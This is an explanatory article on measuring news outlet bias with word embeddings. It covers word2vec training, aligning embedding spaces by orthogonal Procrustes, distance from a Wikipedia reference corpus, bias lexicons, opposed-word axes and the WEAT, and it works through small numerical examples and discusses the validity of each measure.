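# Measuring news outlet bias with word embeddings: distance from a neutral reference corpus and its validity

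## What is outlet bias, and why look for it in word vectors?

Outlet bias is a news outlet's lasting tendency to favour one side through what it covers, whom it quotes or how it words things. The traditional way to measure it is to have people read and rate articles, but this is slow, and the raters have their own biases. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure it from the text alone, using word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a program learns for each word from a body of text, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers train embeddings on one outlet's articles and measure bias either as the outlet's distance from a supposedly neutral text, such as Wikipedia, or as its lean along a chosen direction in the vector space.

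### The forms of outlet bias

Scholars use the term "media bias" loosely. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on detecting media bias by computer, selected from 3,140 candidates, and found that researchers often give different names to similar ideas. It classifies bias by whether it enters through the words, the context within an article, the choice of what to report, or the reader.

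An outlet can be biased in its choice of stories, which Spinde and colleagues call selection or gatekeeping bias. Their example is from the Roosevelt years, when every newspaper in some parts of the United States was hostile to the administration and readers could not get the other side of the story.

Reporters also choose whom to quote, though the taxonomy has no separate type for this. A report on a strike that quotes the company's spokesman at length but no strikers favours the company, even if every sentence is true.

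Outlets can also differ in wording. One writes "estate tax" and another "death tax" for the same levy. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, studied such choices through Wikipedia edits made to remove bias. In a sample of 100 edits, 57 dealt with framing bias, which comes from loaded or one-sided words. In one example, an editor changed "liberated" to "captured" in a sentence about Israeli forces taking the eastern half of Jerusalem. The other 43 dealt with epistemological bias, which affects how believable a statement looks. For example, "claimed" casts more doubt on a statement than "stated" does. Biased words are hard to spot. Given a sentence containing one, their model identified it 34% of the time, and people did only a little better.

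These choices amount to partisan slant when they keep favouring the same political camp. Spinde and colleagues describe how HuffPost and Fox News reported one event. HuffPost presented as fact an action it only assumed Donald Trump would take, while Fox implied that Democrats were exploiting political turmoil. Partisan slant differs from "partisan bias", which in their taxonomy is readers' tendency to judge a report's truth by how well it suits their party. A 1985 study found a related effect among viewers of American television news about the Israeli move into West Beirut. Pro-Arab and pro-Israeli viewers each thought the coverage favoured the other side. Such results are a large part of the appeal of a measure that doesn't rely on human judges.

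### How word2vec turns text into vectors

Word embeddings build on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach is, will guess that it is a leafy green.

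Word2vec, a family of methods from 2013, automates the guess. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues described the version explained here, skip-gram with negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), and trained it on a billion words of news. The program starts by giving every word in the vocabulary two random vectors, one for its role as target and one for its role as neighbour. Each vector usually has 50 to 1,000 numbers.

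A window then slides along the text. Take the sentence "Republicans want to repeal the death tax this year", with the window centred on "tax" and reaching two words to either side. The neighbours are "the", "death", "this" and "year", and each of them forms a true pair with "tax". For every true pair the program also draws a few random words from the vocabulary, say "oboe" and "glacier", and forms false pairs with those. Its task is to tell true pairs from false. It estimates the probability that a pair is true as

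σ(c·w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

where w is the target's vector, c the neighbour's vector, and c·w their dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The error that the program tries to make small, for one true neighbour and k random words, is

L = −[ log σ(c_true·w) + log σ(−c_false,1·w) + … + log σ(−c_false,k·w) ]

After each example, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce L. Suppose "tax" has the target vector (1, 0) and "death" has the neighbour vector (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the estimated probability is 0.5. The probability for a true pair should be 1, so the estimate is 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the program adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of each vector to the other. "Tax" moves to (1, 0.05) and "death" to (0.05, 1). The dot product is now 0.1 and the probability about 0.525. For a false pair, the program subtracts instead of adding,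 which pushes the vectors apart.

The program repeats this at every window position in the text. When training ends, researchers keep the vectors and discard the predictions. Two words that never appear in the same window can still end up with similar vectors because they appear near the same other words. For example, "wrote" ends up near "said".

Two features of the method matter for news. First, the width of the window affects which words count as close. Jurafsky and Martin report that with two words on either side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, whereas with five they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", which are related to Hogwarts by topic but are not schools. Second, each word has a single fixed vector, so the vector for "right" blends the political right, the right to vote and the right-hand lane in whatever proportions the outlet uses them. Later models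 such as BERT compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. If "tax" lies at (3, 4) and "levy" at (8, 6), both invented positions, the dot product is 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48 and the lengths are 5 and 10. The cosine similarity is therefore 48/50 = 0.96, and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, is 0.04. Moving "levy" to (4, 3) would halve its length but leave the similarity unchanged, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. A word at (4, −3) is perpendicular to "tax", so its similarity is 0 and its distance is 1.

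Results from real text are equally clear in easy cases. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near certain words in Wikipedia and treat each word's three counts as a vector. "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

### Stereotypes are a different quantity

There is good evidence that word vectors capture attitudes as well as dictionary meanings, but most of it concerns social stereotypes. In word2vec vectors trained on news, subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest occupation is "homemaker". Jurafsky and Martin also cite work on twentieth-century texts in which the closeness of women's names to the names of occupations tracked the share of women in those jobs. Embeddings tend to exaggerate the gender associations in their training text, so the direction of such effects is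 more trustworthy than their size.

The standard tool here is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two groups of words, such as men's and women's names, are to two sets of attribute words, such as words about career and family. Spinde and colleagues found that most of the studies in their review that trained dense embeddings on a body of text used something like it, often to examine gender. Such a WEAT score measures how a text treats a social group, not which party or cause an outlet favours, because two newspapers with opposite politics can share a stereotype, and a newspaper without it can still campaign for one side. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022) uses WEAT to measure bias about gender, ethnicity and religion in more than 500,000 articles from 47 American online outlets, and treats the outlets' political bias as a separate matter whose interaction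 with these biases is open to study.

### From text to outlet

Word2vec is attractive for measuring outlet bias because it can be trained on everything an outlet has published. It needs no hand-labelled examples of bias, since it learns by predicting words that already appear in the text. But judging an outlet from its text in this way takes five steps, and each is an assumption that can fail.

1. The outlet has lasting habits of wording. It may not. Desks and columnists differ, and part of the text may come from news agencies that supply its rivals too.

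2. Those habits change which words occur together. "Death tax" for "estate tax" does. But Mikolov and colleagues themselves note that word vectors are indifferent to word order, and "police attacked protesters" puts the same words side by side as "protesters attacked police". A fact that the reporter left out has no neighbours at all.

3. Different neighbours produce different vectors, by more than chance would. This takes a great deal of text. When Mikolov and colleagues cut their training data from 33 billion words to 6 billion, accuracy on a test of analogies between phrases fell from 72% to 66%. The collection in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* averages about 11,000 articles per outlet, which at 800 words an article would be some 9 million words. Chance also enters through the random starting vectors and the random false pairs, so that two trainings on identical text can disagree.

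4. Researchers can compare vectors from separate trainings. They cannot do so directly, because each training lays out its space in its own way. They must first rotate or map one space onto the other, a step known as alignment, and a poor fit will look like a difference between the outlets.

5. The remaining difference is bias. It may instead come from anything else that changes the company words keep, such as a paper's interest in farming or its taste for short sentences.

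*Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles* (2021), also led by Spinde, treats part of this chain as a hypothesis to test, which seems right. If the hypothesis holds, the vectors of bias words from different outlets should lie further apart than those of neutral words. The paper compared HuffPost, on the left, with Breitbart, on the right. Even a clear result would not show how much of the gap between two partisan outlets is due to each.

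Researchers therefore want a reference corpus, a body of text that can serve as neutral, and choose Wikipedia because of its neutral point of view policy. According to a summary quoted in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), the policy asks editors to keep an impartial tone and to give each major point of view weight according to its prominence in reliable published sources, not among editors or the public. A proposed common standard for all language editions, printed in June by Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), also ties content to what such sources contain. Having this policy does not guarantee that the articles follow it.

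### Proxies, reliability and validity

Researchers cannot observe bias directly, so they compute a distance in a vector space and use it as a proxy.

Suppose someone wants to know how fat people are but has only a bathroom scale, so they use body weight as a proxy. The proxy's reliability is the degree to which the result stays the same when the measurement is repeated or varied in ways that should not matter. A person who steps off the scale and on again, or moves it to another tile, should get the same reading, but that reading could still be five kilograms off every time.

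Convergent validity is agreement with an independent measure of the same thing. Body weight has some convergent validity as a measure of body fat, because across a large group it generally rises with the amount of fat that an X-ray scan finds. Discriminant validity is evidence that the measure is not simply tracking something else. Weight does badly on this test because it also rises with height and muscle, so a tall rower can outweigh a short man with a paunch.

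Weight on a scale can match body fat measured by a scan fairly well across many people and still rank two particular people in the wrong order, because weight also depends on height. An outlet's distance from Wikipedia could have the same problem. It might match human ratings of bias fairly well across a few dozen outlets even if much of that distance comes from topic and house style.

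## How is an outlet's distance from a neutral corpus computed?

Researchers usually compute the distance by training one word embedding on the outlet's articles and another on a reference corpus such as Wikipedia. They align the two spaces, measure the distance between the two vectors of each shared word, and average these distances into one number. Historical linguists developed most of this procedure to find words whose meaning had changed, by comparing texts from two different decades. According to *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021), it is the predominant approach to finding words that two bodies of text use differently.

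### Collecting the text and training the spaces

The result depends on which text the researcher can get. In *A Bias Aware News Recommendation System*, Patankar, Bose and Khanna (2018) used articles from the New Yorker, the New York Times, the BBC, Fox News and Breitbart. They chose these five partly because their websites had sitemaps, which list a site's pages for web crawlers. If an outlet blocks crawlers or puts its longer reporting behind a paywall, some or all of its text will be missing from the measurement.

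The researcher then has to remove any text that is not journalism. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) lists the ten words whose vectors moved most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. "Romance" is among them because some of the books had advertisements on their covers. On a news site, an appeal for subscriptions at the foot of every article could similarly shift the vectors for "support" or "independent".

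The outlet's text and Wikipedia's need the same cleaning. Many researchers convert text to lowercase, for example, which merges "Labour", the party, with "labour", the common noun. If they did this only to the outlet's text, the vector for "labour" would differ from Wikipedia's for that reason alone.

The next step is to train word embeddings on each text, using the same settings for both. Hamilton and colleagues used windows of four words on either side and vectors of 300 numbers for every decade. *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles* also trained one space per outlet, but had no neutral text. Some researchers train more than once. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) ran word2vec 80 times on the text of each period, aligned the 80 spaces and averaged each word's position to get a steadier estimate than a single run gives.

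### Why the spaces need aligning

Rotating all the vectors in a space together changes none of their dot products, so it doesn't change the error that word2vec is trained to reduce. Training therefore favours no particular orientation, and the one it produces depends on the random starting vectors. As *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) points out, two trainings on the same text can give each word the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates.

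Rotating an embedding space doesn't change the angle between two words within it, such as "tax" and "law". But the angle between the outlet's "tax" and Wikipedia's "tax" depends on how each space is oriented, so it is meaningful only after the two spaces are aligned.

Four words in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. All the positions are invented.

| Word | Reference space | Outlet's space | Cosine before alignment | Outlet's space after a 90-degree turn | Cosine after alignment |
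|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tax | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| law | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| welfare | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| immigration | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.96, −0.28) | −0.936 | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.352 |

Before alignment, the outlet's and the reference's vectors for "welfare" have a cosine of 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, as if the two corpora used the word in unrelated ways. Rotating the outlet's space clockwise by 90 degrees moves every point (a, b) to (b, −a). "Tax", "law" and "welfare" then match their reference vectors exactly, so their earlier distances came entirely from the orientation of the space. "Immigration" moves to (−0.28, 0.96), where its cosine with its reference vector is 0.8 × (−0.28) + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.352. Its cosine distance is 1 − 0.352 = 0.648, which is the only difference between the two spaces that remains after alignment.

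### Finding the rotation

In two dimensions one can find the right turn by eye. In 300 dimensions researchers use a method called orthogonal Procrustes, after the innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit the bed. The orthogonal version forbids the stretching and cutting. Let xᵢ be the outlet's vector for word i and zᵢ the reference vector for the same word. The method looks for the matrix Q that solves

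minimise Σᵢ ‖Q xᵢ − zᵢ‖²  subject to QᵀQ = I

The sum is the total of the squared distances between each rotated outlet vector and its counterpart. The condition QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, restricts Q to rotating or reflecting the space. *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020), whose system used this method in a competition to detect changes of meaning, notes that such a matrix preserves the relationships among the words.

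The problem has an exact solution, so there is no need for trial and error. The researcher first computes

M = Σᵢ zᵢ xᵢᵀ

and then factors it with a standard procedure, singular value decomposition, into M = U S Vᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal matrices, and S only stretches along the axes. Leaving out the stretch gives the answer, Q = U Vᵀ.

With only "tax" and "law" from the example, M is the sum of two matrices. "Tax" contributes one with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and "law" contributes one with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0), so M has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). M is already a pure rotation, so Q equals M. It sends (a, b) to (b, −a), which is the quarter turn in the table.

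The result depends on the words used to fit the rotation, often called anchors. "Tax" and "law" were good anchors because the outlet and the reference use them alike. If the researcher had fitted the rotation on all four words, including "immigration" would have shifted the best rotation to about 105.6 degrees. "Tax", "law" and "welfare", which have not really moved, would then each show a distance of 0.037, and the distance of "immigration" would shrink from 0.648 to 0.409.

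With thousands of anchors, a few words that have moved have little influence on the fit. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* states the underlying assumption that most words have not moved. That seems safe for the same language a decade apart, but less obviously so for a news outlet and an encyclopedia, which differ throughout in tense, sentence length and subject matter. If most words have moved somewhat, the fit will divide the movement among them to minimize the squared gaps, and the size of any one word's distance becomes hard to interpret.

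Some researchers therefore choose the anchors. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), on changes of meaning in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, fits its rotations between centuries on 210 anchor words and reports the error left over after the fit. Reporting this error is good practice because a large one is a sign that the two spaces don't match well under any rotation. The paper also reports the size of the rotation, but this isn't useful as a measure of bias, because a large rotation can come entirely from the arbitrary orientation of the two spaces, as the quarter turn in the example did.

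### A learned linear map

Another way to connect two spaces came from machine translation. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that English words for numbers and animals form much the same pattern in their space as the Spanish words do in theirs. They looked for a matrix W that would carry the one pattern onto the other:

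minimise over W: Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector of a word in one language and zᵢ that of its translation. The sum is the same as before, but W can be any matrix, so it may stretch or skew the space as well as rotate it. It can also map between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The researchers found W by gradient descent, adjusting it a little at a time to reduce the sum. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and chose the word in the other language whose vector was closest to the result.

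They fitted the map on the 5,000 most frequent words and tested it on the next 1,000. From English to Spanish, the first guess matched the dictionary for 33% of words, and one of the first five guesses matched it for 51%. Training on several billion words of news raised these figures to 53% and 75%. The amount of text mattered most for rare words. For words ranked between 15,000 and 19,000 by frequency, one of the first five guesses was correct about 60% of the time with the large collections and 25% with the small ones. Even the small Spanish collection had 84 million words, about nine times the rough estimate above for an average outlet in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*.

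Comparing an outlet with Wikipedia needs no dictionary, since each word serves as its own translation. Letting the map W stretch the vectors can help with translation, but here it can hide the differences being measured. If W in the example is fitted on "tax" and "immigration", a two-by-two matrix can match both words exactly. "Immigration", the only word that really moved, would then get a distance of 0, while "law" and "welfare", which did not move, would get 0.514 and 0.178. Likewise, with vectors of 300 numbers and fewer than 300 anchors, an unrestricted map can usually match every anchor exactly, however differently the outlet uses those words.

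For this reason the orthogonal map is the better default for measuring bias. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* adopts the same restriction for a different reason, which is that a linear map must be orthogonal to keep the overall size of the cloud of words constant. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* instead fits a separate linear map for each word, using that word's nearest neighbours. If the map misplaces the word, the word has probably changed. Separate maps allow for spaces that match better in some regions than others, but each map is fitted to far fewer words.

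### From many words to one number

Once the spaces share an orientation, the researcher computes the cosine distance between the two vectors of each word. Hamilton and colleagues call this semantic displacement:

d(w) = 1 − cos(Q x_w, z_w)

In their test on fiction, they judged that seven of the ten words with the largest word2vec displacements had really changed meaning. One was "headed", which once mostly described the top of a body or object and later a direction of travel. Seven out of ten is a good result for a list of candidates that a scholar will then check in a dictionary. But nobody checks the individual words before they are averaged into an outlet's score, so the score includes the false positives.

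The simplest score for an outlet is the plain average over the set V of words that both texts contain often enough:

D = (1/|V|) Σ d(w), summed over the words w in V

For the four words of the example, D = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.648)/4 = 0.162. Averaging over only "welfare" and "immigration" would give 0.324. Neither value is more correct, and the choice of words is one of the biggest decisions in the procedure.

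Averaging over the whole vocabulary means that nobody has to pick the words, but it can make the bias hard to detect. Suppose an outlet and Wikipedia share 10,000 words, and the outlet's politics have moved 50 of them by 0.648 each. These 50 words add only 0.003 to the average. If the outlet's habit of writing in the past tense moves every verb a little, that could easily add more. Averaging over a list of political words reduces this problem, but choosing the list requires the human judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

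The researcher must also decide how often a word has to occur to be included in the comparison. Hamilton and colleagues ranked only words that made up more than one in 100,000 of the words in both decades. In an outlet's 9 million words, that would mean more than 90 occurrences. A partisan coinage that the outlet uses but Wikipedia doesn't would drop out, since it has no Wikipedia vector to be compared with. Fixed phrases can drop out too, unless they are joined into single units before training, as Mikolov, Le and Sutskever did with frequent phrases such as "ice cream". Otherwise "death tax" has no vector of its own, and the outlet's choice of the phrase affects only the vectors of "death" and "tax".

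A word's displacement depends on how an outlet uses it, and hardly at all on how often. If an outlet printed "terrorist" ten times as often as Wikipedia does, but in the same sort of sentence, the word's vector would barely move. D also has no direction, so two outlets on opposite sides can have the same D, which is why some researchers prefer signed scores.

### Adjusting for word frequency

Rare words tend to have large displacements. Hamilton and colleagues found that more frequent words change meaning more slowly. This pattern may partly reflect a real feature of language, but some of it may be noise, because word2vec has much less data to learn from when a word occurs 90 times than when it occurs 90,000 times.

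Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) dealt with this problem in *Lexical Comparison Between Wikipedia and Twitter Corpora by Using Word Embeddings*. They trained one embedding space on Wikipedia and another on tweets, learned a map from one to the other, and adjusted each word's similarity to itself across the two spaces for the word's frequency. They could then look for words whose usage really differs between the two sources. Their comparison resembles measuring an outlet against Wikipedia, with Twitter in place of the outlet, though they were studying informal language rather than bias.

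A simple adjustment of this kind subtracts the distance that is typical for words of the same frequency:

d_adj(w) = d(w) − average d of words about as frequent as w

Suppose words as common as "immigration" have an average distance of 0.25. Subtracting this from the raw distance for "immigration", 0.648, gives an adjusted distance of 0.398. A rare word such as "filibuster" might have a larger raw distance of 0.70, but if equally rare words average 0.65, its adjusted distance is only 0.05.

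This works well for ranking words, but not for scoring a whole outlet. If the averages come from the same comparison, the distances above and below them cancel out, and every outlet's mean adjusted distance is zero. To score outlets, a researcher would have to take the averages from other comparisons, such as those for a group of other outlets of similar size.

### Comparing neighbours

It is possible to avoid alignment altogether by asking which words lie closest to a given word in each space. Let N_k(w) be the set of the k nearest neighbours of w. The overlap is

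overlap(w) = (number of words in both sets) / k

and 1 minus the overlap serves as a distance. Rotation has no effect on it, because each list of neighbours comes from within one space.

The lists are also easy to read. In the example's reference space, the word nearest to "immigration" is "welfare", with a cosine of 0.96. In the outlet's space, the nearest word is "law", also with a cosine of 0.96, and "welfare" has a cosine of 0.6. An editor can form an opinion about what the outlet is doing more easily from these lists than from a distance of 0.648.

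But a word can lose a neighbour without moving. With k = 1, "welfare" has an overlap of 0, because its nearest neighbour was "immigration" and is now "law". All four words have a new nearest neighbour, so the average distance is 1, the highest possible, although only one word has moved. In a real vocabulary with k in the hundreds, one moving word would matter much less. Still, the result depends on k, and the overlap is the same whether a neighbour dropped just below the cut-off or moved to the other side of the space.

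Hamilton and colleagues also tested a finer version, which tracks the cosine similarity between two words from decade to decade. They used 28 known historical shifts, such as "gay" moving away from "happy" and towards "homosexual". With word2vec and a collection of some 850 billion words from books, every pair moved in the right direction, and 89% of the movements were statistically significant. With a cleaner collection of 410 million words, 87.5% of the pairs moved in the right direction, and 50% of the movements were significant. Word pairs are therefore a sound way to test a specific suspicion about an outlet, given a great deal of text, but someone must choose which pairs to test before they can produce a general score.

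### Averaging whole documents

A third variant uses one embedding space for both texts. The researcher averages the vectors of all the words in the outlet's articles, does the same for the reference corpus, and computes the cosine distance between the two averages. This takes little compute, needs no alignment, and also works for a single article, which is far too short to train a space on.

However, this distance depends only on how often each text uses each word, since a word such as "immigration" has the same vector wherever it occurs. Suppose an outlet mentions "tax" twice for every "law", and the reference mentions "law" twice for every "tax". If the vectors for "tax" and "law" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the averages point along (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their cosine is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 0.8, so the distance is 0.2, even if the outlet never writes a slanted sentence about either. A business newspaper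 would lie far from Wikipedia for this reason alone. An outlet could also use "immigration" in an entirely different way from the reference and still have a distance of 0, if its mix of words had the same average vector.

Averaged vectors reflect which words an outlet chooses, while displacement reflects how it uses them. An outlet can be biased in either way, so the two measures complement each other, and a study that reports only one should specify which.

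### Scoring with a list of biased words

Some researchers count words from a list instead of comparing two texts, and use the neutral text as a source for the list. The best known list is a lexicon from Recasens and colleagues' study of neutrality edits. They collected the full histories of 7,464 Wikipedia articles whose neutrality had been disputed by editors, and kept short edits from revisions whose comments mentioned the neutrality policy. The lexicon includes a word if editors had changed or removed it in at least two of these edits, in at least two different articles.

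The resulting lexicon had 654 words, 433 of which were in neither of two existing lists of subjective and emotional words. Many of those 433 were terms from controversies, such as "abortion" and "same-sex". The lexicon barely improved the researchers' own model, and they suspected that it fitted the articles it came from too closely. Any such list carries this risk, because "abortion" appears in edit wars when people disagree about abortion, but a fair news report on the subject has to use the word too.

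Hube and Fetahu (2018), in *Detecting Biased Statements in Wikipedia*, criticised the lexicon for including words such as "america", "person" and "historical", and used word vectors to build a longer one. They trained word2vec on 11,793 articles about politics from Conservapedia, an encyclopedia written from a right-wing American viewpoint, because they expected it to contain more loaded language than Wikipedia. They then looked up the words nearest to divisive terms such as "media" and "immigrants" and picked by hand the ones that seemed to convey a strong opinion, which gave them 100 seed words. Near "media", they found "arrogance", "whining" and "despises".

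Hube and Fetahu then switched to word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. A single seed word worked poorly there. The words closest to "indoctrinate", for example, included "cajole", "emigrates" and "outflank", which have little to do with bias. So they divided the seeds at random into ten batches of ten, averaged the vectors in each batch, and took the 1,000 words closest to each average. The words closest to the average of the batch containing "indoctrinate" included "hypocritical", "homophobic" and "vilify". They repeated the procedure once with the new words as seeds and ended up with 9,742 words. *Towards Bias Detection in Online Text Corpora*, by Hube, Jäschke and Fetahu, describes the same list but sums the vectors in each batch instead of averaging them. This doesn't affect cosine similarity, because the sum and the average point in the same direction.

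Averaging works here because it cancels what is peculiar to each seed and keeps what the seeds share. But they may share a disapproving tone, which isn't the same as bias. A report that a court found a politician's conduct "demeaning" may be accurate. Hube and Fetahu call the words a "weak proxy" for biased statements, and show that "decried" occurs in both biased and neutral sentences.

They therefore used the share of listed words as one feature among many in a classifier, along with neighbouring words, parts of speech and other word lists. To test it, they had crowdworkers label 1,000 Conservapedia sentences and kept 685, leaving out those with low agreement and those that were biased in ways other than their wording. The classifier was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for a version of the method of Recasens and colleagues and 52%, which is close to guessing, for a classifier based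 on positive and negative sentiment. The workers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which limits how much can be concluded from any accuracy figure based on their labels.

The classifier did somewhat worse on Wikipedia. Hube and Fetahu ran it on 8,302 statements from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles and examined 100 that it had flagged with high confidence. They judged 66 of them to be biased. Accuracy fell somewhat when the classifier moved from one encyclopedia to another, and news is further from either in style. Quotations are an obvious problem, because a newspaper that quotes an angry senator will print many words from the list without endorsing them.

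The recommender that Patankar and colleagues built in 2018 is an application to news. A browser extension shows readers a bias score for the article in front of them and suggests articles on the same topic from other outlets. The score uses the lexicon of Recasens and colleagues:

score = (sentences with at least one listed word) / (all sentences)

An article with 40 sentences, 30 of which contain a listed word, scores 0.75. This score is a proportion, not a distance from Wikipedia or anything else. It also rises with sentence length, so a writer of long sentences will look more biased than a writer of short ones, even if both use listed words at the same rate. If one word in twenty is on the list and the words occur independently, a 10-word sentence has a 40% chance of containing at least one listed word, and a 30-word sentence has a 79% chance.

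The published scores give little reason to think that the measure can rank outlets. For three topics, Patankar and colleagues list one suggested article from each of their five outlets. The BBC's articles have the highest average score, 0.84, followed by Breitbart's at 0.79 and Fox News's at 0.76. The New York Times has the lowest, 0.69. Few people who rate news outlets would call the BBC more biased than Breitbart. However, three articles are far too few to judge an outlet, and the matching was loose. For a January 2018 story about American aid to Pakistan, the Fox News article was from 2007.

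Patankar and colleagues also compared the scores with human opinion. Five users each ranked the articles in three sets of five, with each set on one topic, by how biased they seemed. The researchers report that these rankings "correlated well" with the scores, but give no coefficient. A couple of the users thought they didn't know enough about politics to judge, and the researchers consider five users too few to be meaningful. With only five articles in a set, a rank correlation has to reach 0.9 to be unlikely to occur by chance, so without the coefficients the study is very weak evidence that the score works.

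The users' judgments are not evidence about word vectors either, because the recommender's score is a count of listed words. Two of the three researchers had published a four-page conference paper the year before, *Bias Discovery in News Articles Using Word Vectors* (Patankar and Bose, 2017), but Patankar and colleagues credit the recommender's score to a different paper, from 2016, and to a browser extension.

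## How do scores along a chosen direction differ from plain distance?

Plain distance has no sign, so it can't show which side an outlet favours. To find that out, researchers choose a direction in the vector space, usually by picking words for its two ends, and measure the outlet's position along it.

Suppose a researcher has aligned three outlets' embedding spaces with the reference space and looks up "immigration" in each. The positions below are invented. The second coordinate runs from hostile (negative) to sympathetic (positive), and the third depends on subject matter, such as how much of the coverage is about farm labour.

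| Source | Vector for "immigration" | Cosine distance from the reference | Score on the axis (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Outlet A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Outlet B | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Outlet C | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |

All the vectors have length 1, so each outlet's cosine with the reference is its first coordinate, 0.8, and its distance is 0.2. But A is sympathetic to immigration, B is hostile to it, and C is neither and just writes more about farms. The axis score separates the three because it is the cosine with (0, 1, 0), which equals the second coordinate.

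The difference grows when the researcher averages over many words. Cosine distances are never negative, so every departure from the reference adds to the total, whatever its cause. Scores along a direction can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. This removes some noise, but an outlet that is warm towards refugees and equally cold towards labour migrants could average zero.

### Building an axis from opposed words

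The usual recipe comes from sociology. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, wanted to trace how Americans' ideas of social class changed over the twentieth century, and built an axis for each aspect of class from pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor". They subtracted one vector of each pair from the other and averaged the differences:

a = (1/|P|) Σ (p⁺ − p⁻), summed over the pairs in P

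The score of a word w is its cosine with this average:

score(w) = (w·a) / (‖w‖ ‖a‖)

Averaging the differences between paired words cancels whatever is specific to one pair. If "welcome" minus "unwelcome" is (0.2, 1, 0) and "deserving" minus "undeserving" is (−0.2, 1, 0), the average is (0, 1, 0), which is the axis in the table.

A score of zero means that the word's vector is perpendicular to the axis. On Kozlowski and colleagues' affluence axis, "baseball" and "basketball" were close to zero, "golf" and "tennis" were on the rich side, and "boxing" was on the poor side. "Immigration" might score zero because an outlet writes about it neutrally, because it prints sympathetic and hostile pieces in equal number, or because the outlet's coverage has nothing to do with either attitude. The last is the default, since two directions chosen at random in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within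 about 0.06 of zero. Scores as large as 0.6 are therefore rare outside invented examples.

In the paper's first version, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) checked such axes against a survey. They asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, such as steak, on scales from feminine to masculine, white to African American, and working class to upper class. With word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the axis scores correlated with the ratings at 0.88 for gender and 0.70 for race. The correlation for race fell to 0.17 with vectors trained on books. For class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60 across four sets of vectors. An axis can therefore match people's ratings very well, but a good match on one axis does little to guarantee a good match on another.

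In the same paper, the gender axis accounted for 0.57% of all the variation among words in the Google News vectors, the race axis for 0.48% and the class axis for 0.47%. If a political axis is similar, more than 99% of the variation that could affect a plain distance lies in other directions, which helps to explain why distance and axis scores can disagree so much.

Kozlowski and colleagues also built an axis from liberal to conservative. "Prius" and "latte" fell on the liberal side, and "golf" and "steak" on the conservative side. These placements are plausible, but they show what the news associates with liberals, not whether the coverage is favourable. A columnist who writes about latte-drinking liberals brings "latte" closer to "liberal" whether the column mocks or praises them. To measure favour, a researcher has to score the parties or causes on an axis that runs from good to bad, or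 from sympathetic to hostile.

The score also depends on where the researcher builds the axis. If each outlet's axis comes from its own vectors, the word and the axis lie in the same space, so the score needs neither alignment nor a reference corpus. But the axis may then mean different things in different outlets, for example if one of them mostly uses "welcome" sarcastically. Building a single axis in the reference corpus's space and rotating the outlets' vectors to match keeps the meaning fixed but brings back alignment errors.

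### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT compares two groups of words instead of scoring one word at a time. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. Let X and Y be two equally large sets of target words, and A and B two sets of attribute words. The association of one word w with the attributes is

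s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

and the effect size is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

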